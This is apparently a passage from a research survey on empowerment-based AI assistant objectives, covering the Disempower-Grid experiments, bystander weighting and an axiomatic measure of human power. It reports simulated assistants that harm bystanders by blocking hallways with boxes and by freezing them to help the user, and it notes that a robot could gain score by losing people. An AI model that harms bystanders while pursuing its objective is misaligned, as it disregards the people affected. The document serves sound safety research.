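Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, uses a minimum over people as a veto. The agent scores each action from 0 to 1 for every person it affects, and the lowest of these becomes the action's score. The agent may choose freely among actions that score at least ½. If no action does, it may choose among those with the highest score. Unlike a weight such as α_2, this veto holds however large the agent's own reward becomes. In 486 test episodes in small simulated worlds, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm.

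The fallback prevents a standstill, but it can remove the protection. In one of Balogh's worlds, people ask for water, and a person whose request isn't met by its deadline scores 0.2. Suppose two requests are due at once and the agent can serve only one. The lowest score is 0.2 whether the agent serves either person or ignores both to work on its own task. The rule permits all three actions, so whether anyone gets water depends on the agent's own reward. With leximin's tie-breaker, the agent would have to serve one of them.

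## Helping one person beside a bystander: the Disempower-Grid experiments

Balogh's agent has to score its actions for everyone they affect, but most assistants, including the personal AI agents now in wide use, serve the person who set them up. Everyone else present is a bystander. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds, to find out what happens to a bystander's empowerment when an assistant maximizes only the user's.

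The work has three versions, and their results differ. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first described the problem in a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. Their example was a caregiving robot that supports one person's independence in a home that may be shared with relatives and caregivers. They reported that extending empowerment to several people could help one person without harming another. Their full paper of November 2025 tested one such extension, which protected the bystander but made the assistant less useful to the user. The 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, with Zhang as an additional author, adds a theorem, 400 generated layouts and a comparison with assistants that infer the user's goal.

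### A loss compared with another assistant

Bystander disempowerment is a difference between two assistants:

D_B = V_B(π_ref) − V_B(π_A)

V_B(π) is the bystander's average empowerment when the assistant follows the policy π. π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant, such as one that does nothing or acts at random. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive.

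The choice of reference matters, as it does for penalties on side effects. A random assistant leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an idle one does, because it moves into hallways and pushes boxes around. Suppose a bystander has 0.30 bits of empowerment beside an idle assistant, 0.25 beside a random one and 0.27 beside the trained one. The trained assistant then disempowers the bystander relative to the idle assistant but empowers them relative to the random one.

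The theorem in the revision gives a condition under which a loss is certain. It concerns situations in which the assistant systematically trades the bystander's empowerment for the user's. Let η be the share of time that these situations take up, and δ_B the least that the bystander loses in them on average. The bystander may gain in other situations, and ε_out is the most that those gains can add to the overall average. Then

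D_B ≥ η · δ_B − ε_out

and the bystander must lose whenever η · δ_B exceeds ε_out. If tradeoffs take up 30% of the time and cost the bystander at least 0.2 bits, for example, they lower the average by at least 0.06 bits. Gains that add at most 0.04 bits cannot make up for that.

The user's gain does not appear in this inequality. An assistant with a user-only objective will accept any loss to the bystander, however large, for the slightest gain to the user. The theorem mostly just identifies the quantities a designer needs to add up, and only experiments can show how often the condition holds.

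### Boxes, a narrow hallway and two people with goals

Each world is a grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Each person earns a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal. Neither person's reward depends on the other's, so the rewards don't make them compete. The goal-agnostic assistants don't know either goal.

In the November paper, Yang and colleagues first trained the user and the bystander together with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the assistant acted at random. They chose a random assistant so that neither person would learn to expect help or obstruction. They then froze both people's policies and trained the assistant beside them. In the revision, the simulated people plan routes to their goals.

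The people do not adapt to what the assistant has learned in either version. A real bystander who found a box in the hallway might move it, complain or start using the hallway earlier in the day. A real user might ask the assistant to keep the bystander out of the way. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the assistant's objective before anybody responds to it.

The estimate of empowerment looks three steps ahead. For each action a that a person could take now, the program simulates many short futures. In the first step, the person takes action a and everyone else moves at random. In the two remaining steps, everyone moves at random, including the person. The program records where the person ends up, which gives a distribution P_a over the cells x of the grid, and compares it with the average distribution P over all actions:

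E = (1/|A|) · Σ_a Σ_x P_a(x) · log2(P_a(x) / P(x))

Here |A| is the number of actions. This is effective empowerment for a person who acts at random, and it measures how much the person's position three steps later depends on their first action.

If a person can move in four directions or stay put, and nobody else is near, the formula gives about 0.71 bits on an open floor, 0.30 in the middle of a long hallway one cell wide, and 0.11 at the closed end of such a hallway. With boxes on all four sides, it gives zero. It also gives zero for a person the assistant has frozen, because their next action has no effect.

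The estimate misses some losses because its horizon is short. If the assistant blocks a hallway four cells away from the bystander, the estimate stays at 0.30 bits, even if the hallway was the only way out. The formula also includes only the person's own position, so the estimate doesn't change when someone loses control of an object, such as a key.

### Four assistants in grids built by hand

The November paper used four example grids, each with a different kind of assistant. In all of them, the user started stuck in a corner.

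The first assistant walked around the grid and could push or pull the boxes next to it. It freed the user, but it also pushed a box to the right, which blocked the hallway the bystander needed to get out. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back, but it never did, because its objective did not depend on the hallway.

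The second assistant could push boxes but not pull them, so some of its moves were irreversible. It helped the user less than the first assistant did and disempowered the bystander about as much. In this grid, restricting the assistant's actions did little to reduce its side effects, although such restrictions are a common proposal for that purpose.

The third assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid to a neighboring free cell. It could not block anyone itself, but it still used the boxes to disempower the bystander.

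The fourth had the same power over boxes and could also freeze the bystander for four steps. Although it wasn't rewarded for freezing, it froze the bystander more often as training went on, and more freezing was associated with more empowerment for the user and less for the bystander. Freezing probably helps the user because a bystander who moves unpredictably sometimes occupies the cell the user is trying to enter, which weakens the link between the user's actions and their results.

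Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four goal-agnostic objectives, including empowerment and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice and entropic choice. The bystander lost empowerment in all four grids under each objective, and every effect was statistically significant.

They then made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. They counted a variation as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose from the first five rounds of training to the last five while the bystander's fell. This happened in 106 of the 110. In the other four, a goal in the hallway prevented the assistant from pushing the box into place.

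The 96% figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions were the same in all 110 variations. The objective ignores goals, so moving them hardly changes the assistant's task, and the variations come close to repeating one test 110 times. They do show that the loss doesn't depend on the user and the bystander wanting conflicting things. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time.

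### Generated layouts and the comparison with goal inference

The revision replaces the variations with 400 randomly generated layouts on 5×5 grids. The generator scatters walls, finds a cell where boxes can trap the user, and puts boxes around it. It then chooses a start and a goal for the bystander and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. It discards any layout in which the boxes leave the bystander without a route to their goal at the start.

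The revision also tests assistants that infer the user's goal from the user's behavior and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
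| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the range in the middle column, 27% to 56%, as evidence that empowering one person can disempower another. This range is a better guide to how often that happens than the 106 of 110, because the walls and starting positions vary, but it is not an estimate for homes or offices. Every layout starts with a trapped user, so the assistant has to move something, and a 25-cell grid has few places to put a box where it is in nobody's way. The percentages also count layouts rather than bits of empowerment lost, so a slight loss counts the same as a complete one.

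The assistants cause these losses in three ways. An assistant with a body can block a passage by standing in it or leaving a box there. Boxes can also close off the cells around the bystander, which is worse than a blocked passage because the bystander may be unable to go anywhere. Only the last kind of assistant can freeze the bystander, who then can do nothing until the freeze ends.

Under the empowerment objective, the two most capable assistants did the least harm. The assistant that can only push boxes had the highest rate of harm, probably because it cannot undo a bad push. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to free the user, including some that leave the bystander's route alone, and it has no body that could block anyone. Adding the ability to freeze the bystander made little difference, and the drop from 31% to 27% could be chance. Freezing advances this objective only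 when the bystander is close enough to interfere with the user's next three steps.

Goal inference produced higher rates with every kind of assistant, and the difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze people. This is probably because an assistant helping the user reach a single destination needs to keep only one route clear. It can leave boxes anywhere else, and freezing the bystander keeps them out of that route. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has to keep several directions open for the user, and the bystander can use some of the same space.

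Yang and colleagues had presented the November results as a challenge to the belief that goal-agnostic objectives are safer than pursuing an inferred goal. The comparison in the revision suggests that goal-agnostic objectives are safer for bystanders, although still far from safe. Knowing the user's goal doesn't protect the bystander, because both kinds of assistant leave the bystander out of the objective. It can even make things worse, since an assistant that better understands what the user needs can treat more of the bystander's options as irrelevant.

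### Adding the bystander to the objective

The November paper tested the simplest remedy, in which the assistant maximizes the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's estimated empowerment. The test used the 106 layouts where the user-only objective had caused disempowerment. Yang and colleagues call this sum joint empowerment, a name that van der Heiden and colleagues had already given to the influence of a whole team acting as one. Yang and colleagues predicted that the sum would fail to prevent disempowerment, but the results contradicted their prediction.

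With the sum as the assistant's objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. The appendix reverses these proportions, listing 51 layouts in which it rose and 55 in which it did not. Where it rose, it ended up 2.08% higher on average than with a random assistant. In the other layouts, it ended up 0.59% lower on average, which was not statistically significant.

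These group results are weaker than they look because Yang and colleagues sorted the layouts by what had happened to the bystander and then tested each group. The first group was therefore bound to show a rise. The second group's average was close to zero, but some of its bystanders may still have had small losses, and the appendix still labels these layouts as disempowerment. In the comparison across all 106 layouts, which does not depend on this sorting, the bystander had significantly more empowerment under the sum than under the user-only objective.

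Compared with the user-only objective, the sum also significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's, so it affected people's goals as well as their empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that an increase in empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain anything they want, so this effect could not be inferred from the empowerment results alone.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sum may not be an effective objective for assistance, because the user, whom the assistant is there to help, loses so much. The user loses only in comparison with an assistant that ignores the bystander. In the original push-and-pull grid, both people had more empowerment and more reward with the sum than with an assistant that acted at random.

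Maximizing a sum can sacrifice one person whenever another gains more, yet it mostly protected the bystander here. This is probably because blocking the hallway gained the user no more than stepping aside would have, so any positive weight on the bystander's empowerment would have been enough to prevent it. The experiment shows that using a sum can prevent careless harm, but not what would happen if the user really needed the box in the hallway.

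### Who should bear the cost

Whether the user's loss is an objection to the equal-weight sum depends on what the user was entitled to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classifies an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favors either the user or society at the other's expense. A critic could argue that the user-only objective disproportionately favors the user and that the equal-weight sum disproportionately favors society. Both criticisms depend on what counts as disproportionate, and the paper proposes that societies settle such questions through fair deliberation about principles.

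The same work discusses one candidate, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may use AI as they like unless they harm others. In the grids, this principle would forbid the assistant from blocking the bystander's hallway but would not require it to improve the bystander's position. The equal-weight sum goes further, because it gives one bit of the bystander's empowerment the same weight as one bit of the user's.

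*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) takes an intermediate position for the language model Claude. It distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude acts on from everyone else in a conversation. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing their interests. This suggests giving a bystander a positive weight, but a smaller one than the user's.

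A designer could express this by maximizing E_U + λ · E_B, where E_U is the user's empowerment, E_B is the bystander's and λ is between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues tested only λ = 0 and λ = 1. An invented example shows why it is hard to choose a value in between. The user starts with no options, and the bystander starts with 0.30 bits of empowerment. The assistant can step aside, push a box into the hallway, or spend most of its time clearing space for the bystander.

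| Plan | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 0.65 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step aside | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Push the box | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Clear space for the bystander | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The assistant pushes the box if λ is below about 0.53 and neglects the user if λ is above 0.8. It steps aside, which helps the user a good deal and harms nobody, only if λ is between those values.

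With more bystanders, the range can disappear. Suppose there are five, the box would harm one of them, and clearing space would help each of the five as much as before. Preventing the push still requires a λ above 0.53, but the assistant now neglects the user once λ exceeds 0.16, so no weight makes it step aside.

A limit on harm would avoid this. The assistant could maximize the user's empowerment on the condition that D_B is not positive for any bystander. It would then step aside however many bystanders there were. This resembles the negative-change rule of Alamdari and colleagues, except that no benefit to the user could outweigh a bystander's loss. The limit should apply to averages over time, since a limit at every step could cause gridlock, as in the one-lane corridor.

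Research on language models that serve several users at once has not settled how to set the weights either. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a priority weight that somebody outside the system has to specify, and leaves weights that vary by task to future work. It also adds strict rules about whose requests take precedence and who may see which information. The precedence rules settle conflicts between requests, so they offer little to a bystander, who has usually not requested anything.

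### What the assistant would have to know about bystanders

To include a bystander in the sum, the assistant has to estimate what each of that person's possible actions would lead to. This is easy in Disempower-Grid because the program has a complete list of the bystander's moves. Yang and colleagues point out that the requirement may be unrealistic with several bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do. For example, if the assistant assumes that a bystander in a wheelchair can climb over a low box as easily as one on foot, it will overlook that a box left in a hallway can block the wheelchair user's way.

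Existing assistants have trouble even telling people apart. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants that were set up for one user but came to involve other people. Some assistants confused speakers in a group, and some attached one household member's history to another. In spoken conversations, a person nearby could change a request the user had started, because the assistant mistook that person's voice for the user's. An assistant that makes such mistakes could also credit one person's options to another.

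The review provides evidence from outside grid worlds that serving one user can harm others, although most of the harms differ from those in the grids. Chen and colleagues identified 118 risks, 94 of which had empirical support from the studies they reviewed. Many involve private information reaching the wrong person or an assistant interrupting people. A smart-home assistant shared by people who prefer different temperatures is closer to the grids, because whoever it obeys controls the heating for everyone.

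We cannot tell from these numbers how often assistants harm bystanders, because Chen and colleagues excluded 65 papers that did not clearly link an assistant to a risk to people. People who never operate the assistant also receive less attention than those who do, making up 23 of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues recorded for additional people.

A developer monitoring an assistant after release would face the same lack of information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a test that compares how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often those goals would be met by chance. A developer could calculate both rates from records of interactions, but the records would have to show which goal a person was pursuing. They would contain little evidence of this for a bystander who never speaks to the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training an assistant on this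 measurement, because doing so would corrupt the measurement. Their theory covers one person, and they describe it as a starting point for work on several.

### A minimum or a product in the same grids

Yang and colleagues did not test a minimum or a product, and each of their grids has only one bystander. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a sum would sacrifice one bystander for several others, or whether a different rule would protect the bystander with less loss to the user.

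In the invented example with one bystander, both rules would do better than the equal-weight sum. The minimum is 0.30 bits if the assistant steps aside, 0.11 if it pushes the box and 0.20 if it clears space for the bystander. The products are 0.120, 0.055 and 0.110, respectively. Under either rule the assistant steps aside, and neither rule requires choosing a weight.

The minimum and the product would lead to different behavior if the bystander had more options than the user. Suppose the bystander stands on an open floor with 0.71 bits of empowerment, the user has 0.40, and the assistant can bring both to 0.50 by moving a box closer to the bystander. This raises the minimum from 0.40 to 0.50 but lowers the product from 0.284 to 0.25, so an assistant maximizing the minimum moves the box, while one maximizing the product leaves it alone. Maximizing the minimum protects bystanders from falling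 below the user, but it can still disempower them.

Freezing would expose the same weakness in the minimum and the product as the sleeping person in the building did. While the user is stuck in the corner with no options, both are zero whether or not the bystander is frozen, so the assistant would have a reason to freeze the bystander if that freed the user sooner. Once the user is free, the assistant would avoid freezing the bystander. With a tie-breaker such as leximin, the assistant would no longer be indifferent between freezing and not freezing, but the tie-breaker might not outweigh the benefit of freeing the user earlier.

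Experiments could test all of this with little computing time. In the November paper, training the people and the assistant on one layout took 55 seconds per objective on a single graphics card. At that speed, training on all 106 layouts would take less than two hours for each rule.

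## Deriving an inequality-averse measure of total human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a rule that can lie anywhere between the sum and the minimum of people's bits, depending on a parameter ξ, and tries out the objective in a small simulation. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is purely theoretical and derives most of the formula from axioms, which are general conditions that a measure of people's power should meet.

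The objective scores how well each person could attain each of many possible goals. It then combines these scores into one figure per person, the figures for all people into one figure per moment, and the figures for all moments into one long-term figure. The robot tends to choose actions that raise the long-term figure.

### From goals to individual power

A goal in this framework is a set of states, namely those in which the person would have what they want. The robot doesn't guess which goal a person actually has. It works with a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act if they had each one. The capability C of person h to attain goal g is

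C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s, and otherwise C(s) = γ_h · E[C(s′)]

E is the expected value over the next state s′, and C is zero if the world ends before the person reaches the goal. The discount factor γ_h is below 1, so C is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for each step it takes. With γ_h = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The axioms for this part of the derivation don't determine the exact formula, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they picked the easiest version.

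Individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

I_h(s) = log2 Σ_g C(s)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals immediately and for certain has log2(k) bits of power, which equals their empowerment. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options. Suppose Anna can choose between two certain outcomes, while Ben can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, Anna still has log2(2 × 1²) = 1 bit, but Ben has log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

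Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric around zero. A person who can attain any of k goals at will has log2(k) bits, and a person who gets one of the k goals purely at random has −log2(k) bits.

### How individual power differs from empowerment

The light switch that does the opposite a tenth of the time gives about 0.53 bits of empowerment. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, it gives log2(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits of individual power, because the person gets what they want nine times out of ten. A switch that works at random gives no empowerment and −1 bit of individual power. (Negative values can occur when the possible goals concern only final outcomes, as they do in this example and the next two.)

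The larger difference is in how the two measures model human behavior. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, so it describes what a flawless person could do, whereas individual power depends on what the person would probably do, including mistakes. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, and the robot decides how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal.

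| Options offered | Chance that the person gets what they want | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power at ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 56% | 3.17 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 9% | 6.64 | −0.25 |

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as it could, whereas one that maximizes individual power would stop at nine. In general, the second assistant would stop at (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where e^β is how many times more likely the person is to choose the option they want than any particular other option. It would therefore offer more options to a person who makes fewer mistakes.

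The model also accounts for what people know. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot has two buttons and can perform one of two tasks. If it tells the person what each button does and commits to that, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit of power. If the robot keeps its plan secret, the person can only press at random and has −1 bit, less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot performed one of the tasks without asking. Empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the robot explains the buttons, since they work either way.

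This makes individual power a better description of what someone can achieve, but only if the model of their behavior is right. If a robot underestimates how well a person can choose among many options, it will withhold some that the person could have used. Heitzig and Potham identify the behavior model as a possible source of convenient inaccuracies and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

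The list of goals matters just as much. Individual power ignores useless toggles only if the designer doesn't list their positions as separate goals. The list also affects comparisons between people. If the designer splits each of Ben's goals into ten variants, and Ben can attain every variant as easily as the original, his measured power rises by 3.3 bits and he appears to need less help. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes making every state a possible goal so that nobody has to draw up a list, but the toggles would then count toward individual power again.

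### Nine axioms for combining people

The step across people is

P(s) = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

Each person contributes a term 2^(−ξ·I_h) to the formula, which we can call their shortfall. At ξ = 1, someone with no choice has a shortfall of 1, someone with 1 bit has ½, and someone with 7 bits has 1/128. The present total power, P, rises as the sum of these shortfalls falls. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from nine axioms.

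| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| P0, individualism | Total power depends only on how much power each person has. |
| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference which person has which amount. |
| P2, continuity and increase | Total power changes without jumps, and it rises if one person gains and nobody else changes. |
| P3, independence | Someone with the same power in two situations has no influence on which of the two ranks higher. |
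| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. |
| P5, delay invariance | Postponing everybody's goals equally does not change which of two situations ranks higher. |
| P6, inequality aversion | Moving power from someone with more to someone with less raises the total, provided the second person does not overtake the first. |
| P7, limited trade-off | If two people are equally powerful, one of them can suffer a loss that no gain to the other makes up for. |
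| P8, additivity for one person | If there is only one person, the totals for two unrelated sets of options add up. |

A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu implies that any rule for three or more people that satisfies the first four axioms, P0 to P3, ranks situations by the separable sum Σ f(I_h), where f is the same increasing function for everybody. Each person contributes a separate term mainly because of P3, which prevents people whose power stays the same from affecting the ranking.

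P5 narrows down f. Postponing everybody's goals multiplies every C by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from every person. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, for instance, a delay of about 35 steps costs each person one bit. The ranking must therefore stay the same when everybody loses equally many bits, and only three kinds of function have this property:

- f = 2^(ξ·I), which grows exponentially. At ξ = 1, this is the sum of people's options.
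- f = I, the sum of people's bits.
- f = −2^(−ξ·I), the negative of the shortfall.

Both sums from the building example are on this list, and maximizing either one left C with nothing. P6 and P7 each exclude both sums, which leaves only the third function. Moving power to a less powerful person lowers the sum of options and leaves the sum of bits the same, which violates P6. Neither sum has an upper limit, so a large enough gain can make up for any loss, which violates P7.

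This result follows from P0 to P5, because P4 makes P6 and P7 unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham's own proof implies this, although they state the result as also requiring P6 or P7. A person with unlimited power can leave the total unchanged only if f levels off as power grows, and neither of the first two functions does. Accepting P0 to P5 therefore means accepting inequality aversion, even though none of those six axioms mentions inequality.

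The logarithm comes from P8. For one person with two unrelated sets of options, the shortfall is the product 2^(−ξ·I_1) × 2^(−ξ·I_2), which the logarithm turns into a sum. The logarithm does not change how situations rank at a single moment. With only one person, P equals ξ · I_h, so values of P computed with different ξ are not comparable.

The derivation has a gap that is easy to close. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires that at least one possible goal hold in every state. Every person then always has some goal with C = 1, so no delay can multiply all their capabilities by a factor below 1, and P5 as written never applies. The proof works if P5 instead refers directly to everybody losing the same number of bits, or if goals concern only final outcomes.

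### Between the sum of bits and the minimum

When ξ is close to zero, 2^(−ξ·I) is approximately 1 − 0.69 · ξ · I. The total shortfall of n people with T bits between them is then about n − 0.69 · ξ · T, so the rule ranks situations by their total bits. When ξ is large, the largest shortfall dominates the total. At ξ = 10, someone with 2 bits has a shortfall about a thousand times that of someone with 3 bits, so the rule ranks situations much as it would if it counted only the person with the fewest bits.

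The table applies the rule to the three arrangements of the building.

| Arrangement | Bits of A, B, C | P at ξ = 0.1 | P at ξ = 1 | P at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 7, 7, 0 | −1.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate | 5, 5, 2 | −1.19 | 1.68 | 3.96 |
| Equal | 3, 3, 3 | −1.28 | 1.42 | 4.42 |

At ξ = 1, the intermediate arrangement ranks first. Moving to the equal one would reduce C's shortfall from 1/4 to 1/8 but raise A's and B's from 1/32 to 1/8 each, and their combined increase is larger than C's reduction. At ξ = 2, C's shortfall falls from 1/16 to 1/64 while A's and B's rise from about 1/1000 to 1/64 each, so the equal arrangement ranks first. The ranking changes at ξ ≈ 1.45.

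The lopsided arrangement ranks first whenever ξ is below 0.2, and the rule still satisfies all nine axioms at those values, including the two about inequality and limited trade-offs. The axioms therefore determine the form of the rule, but whether it sacrifices C depends on ξ, which the designer has to choose.

The rule handles D, the sleeping person whom nobody can help, better than the minimum does. D's shortfall is 1 in every arrangement, so it cancels out of the comparison, as P3 requires. Measurement errors are also less harmful. If a noisy estimate gives D 0.01 bits under a plan that leaves A, B and C with 1 bit each, the equal arrangement still ranks higher unless ξ exceeds about 6.2.

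Economists and engineers have long used the same family of formulas, called α-fairness, for incomes and network capacity. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces it to Atkinson's work on ranking income distributions. α-fairness ranks outcomes as the generalized mean M_p does, with α = 1 − p, so α = 1 corresponds to the product. Heitzig and Potham's rule is α-fairness with α = 1 + ξ, applied to each person's effective number of options, 2^(I_h). As ξ approaches 0, the rule approaches the product of options, or equivalently the sum of bits, and for any positive ξ it is more averse to inequality than that. At ξ = 1, α is 2, which describes how the internet's TCP protocol shares bandwidth among connections.

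### What ξ = 1 means in numbers of options

The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, mainly to protect a person's last choice between two options. At this value, someone with k certain options has a shortfall of 1/k, which makes trades between people easy to calculate. According to Heitzig and Potham, when k is large, the robot can make up for taking away one of a person's k options by giving at least two more options to someone else who has k, or at least five more to someone who has 2k.

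The second rate is steep because the value of an extra option falls with the square of the number a person already has. For someone with twice as many options, each extra one counts about a quarter as much, so four don't quite equal one for the person with fewer. At ξ = 2, each would count about an eighth as much.

These rates apply only when people have many options. If a person with 10 options loses one, someone with 20 must gain six to make up for it. If a person with three loses one, someone else with three must gain three, and no gain for a person with six would be enough.

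Surveys about income offer some guidance on ξ. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, cite two that estimated people's average inequality aversion on the α scale. One found 2.9 among students, and the other found 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. If people felt the same way about options as about income, ξ would be roughly 1.9 to 2.3, which would lead to the equal arrangement in the building. That assumption is very uncertain, because people know what it is like to have half as much money, but few have an opinion about having half as many attainable goals. Fleurbaey and Zambrano also point out that answers can depend on how a survey presents the tradeoff.

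### Axioms that a designer could reject

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how much inequality aversion they require, but defend them with the idea that individuals have minimal rights. Several of the other axioms are also open to dispute.

P1, anonymity, doesn't suit an assistant that works for one user. Dropping it allows each person to have their own weight, so the total shortfall becomes Σ w_h · 2^(−ξ·I_h). Giving someone a weight of w has the same effect as subtracting log2(w)/ξ bits from their power. At ξ = 1, for example, doubling the user's weight is equivalent to subtracting one bit. Unlike a weight in a plain sum, this weight matters less as the user gains power.

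P2 excludes the minimum, which doesn't rise when someone other than the worst-off person gains. It also excludes leximin, which is discontinuous. A designer who wants strict priority for the worst-off person has to give up P2 or approximate that priority with a large ξ.

Without P3, a person's weight could depend on their rank, as in the generalized Gini function. That function satisfies P1, P2, P5 and P6, so inequality aversion alone doesn't single out the exponential rule. However, the Gini function violates P7, because a large enough gain to one person makes up for any loss to another.

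Under P4, adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. At ξ = 1, P is 1.42 for three people with 3 bits each and 0.42 for six such people, although nobody is worse off. This does no harm while the set of people is fixed, as it is in both papers. But if the robot stopped counting people who left or died, it could raise P by losing them. Dividing the total shortfall by the number of people would stop P from falling merely because the group is larger, and it would not change any ranking within a fixed group. P4 would then no longer hold, and P6 or P7 would have to exclude the two sums.

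The case for P5 is stronger than its name suggests. Adding five bits of choice outside the building for everyone changed which arrangement had the highest product. It cannot change the ranking under the exponential rule, because everyone gains the same number of bits. If only A has the five extra bits, the top-ranked arrangement under the exponential rule at ξ = 1 changes from the intermediate one to the equal one. This is reasonable, because A's options outside make losing options inside less harmful.

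But P5 also has a drawback. Fleurbaey and Zambrano ask how much one of two equally well-off people may lose so that the other can gain without limit. Their paper is about income, but the same mathematics applies to bits. Under the exponential rule, the most that person may lose is 1/ξ bits, regardless of where the two started. At ξ = 1, that is one bit, or half of the person's options. Someone with 10 bits keeps at least 9, but someone with less than 1 bit can lose everything. Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest that this lack of a guarantee for people who start with little may be a serious disadvantage. At ξ = 0.1, the limit is 10 bits, which explains why P7 gave C no protection in the building.

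The alternative is to require that multiplying everyone's bits by a common factor, rather than adding a common amount, leaves the ranking unchanged. This leads to the generalized mean M_p of people's bits. For p below zero, it guarantees each person a fixed fraction of their bits. At p = −1 the fraction is one half, so someone with 7 bits could fall to 3.5 (from 128 options to about 11), while someone with 1 bit would keep at least half a bit. For p at or above zero, which includes the product, there is no guarantee. The drawbacks are that the ranking again depends on how much of people's lives the measure covers, and that one person stuck at zero bits again makes all situations look equally bad.

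Other axioms would lead to other values of α. John Nash's conditions for a fair bargain lead to α = 1, which means adding up bits when applied to numbers of options. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that this derivation relies on a strong axiom that rules out comparing amounts between people. Heitzig and Potham's axioms assume such comparisons are possible, since P6 and P7 are meaningful only if we can tell who has more power.

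Even P0 is debatable, since it ignores what people can do together. If a safe needs two keys and Anna and Ben each hold one, they can open it together but neither can open it alone. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the collective power of every group, but for a population of n people that would mean measuring 2^n − 1 groups.

### From a single moment to a policy

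The long-term total starting at time t is

L(s_t) = −log2 E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η · P(s_u)))^ρ]

where u runs over the present and all later steps. The term 2^(−η·P) is the total shortfall raised to the power η. With ρ = 1, the robot therefore looks for the smallest expected sum of these terms over time, with less weight on later steps because its discount factor γ_r is below 1. The formula combines people first and moments second, and an appendix gives the reverse order.

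The parameter η sets how much it matters that power stays steady over time. Suppose two people can either take turns, with 1 and 2 bits at the first step and 2 and 1 at the second, or both have 1 bit at the first step and 2 at the second. At ξ = 1, the total shortfalls at the two steps are 0.75 and 0.75 if they take turns, and 1 and 0.5 otherwise. Without discounting, the two plans tie at η = 1, and taking turns scores higher when η is above 1 and lower when it is below 1.

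The parameter ρ does something similar for risk. Suppose one action leads to a discounted sum of exactly 1, and another to 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. At ρ = 1 the risky action is better because its average, 0.95, is lower. At ρ = 2 the safe action is better because it still gives 1, while the risky one gives about 1.1. The robot can compute L step by step from the value of the next state only if ρ = 1, which is a strong practical reason to choose that setting.

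The average is over what actually happens to people, not what each can expect beforehand, so drawing lots to decide who ends up with no options does not improve the unequal arrangement's score.

Heitzig and Potham use axioms for time and risk that resemble those for people, and again get three families of functions for each. Here they choose the family with positive η and ρ because they want the robot to avoid uneven and uncertain outcomes.

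Finally, the robot picks each action a with a probability proportional to

2^(β_r · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = −log2 E[2^(−L(s′))]

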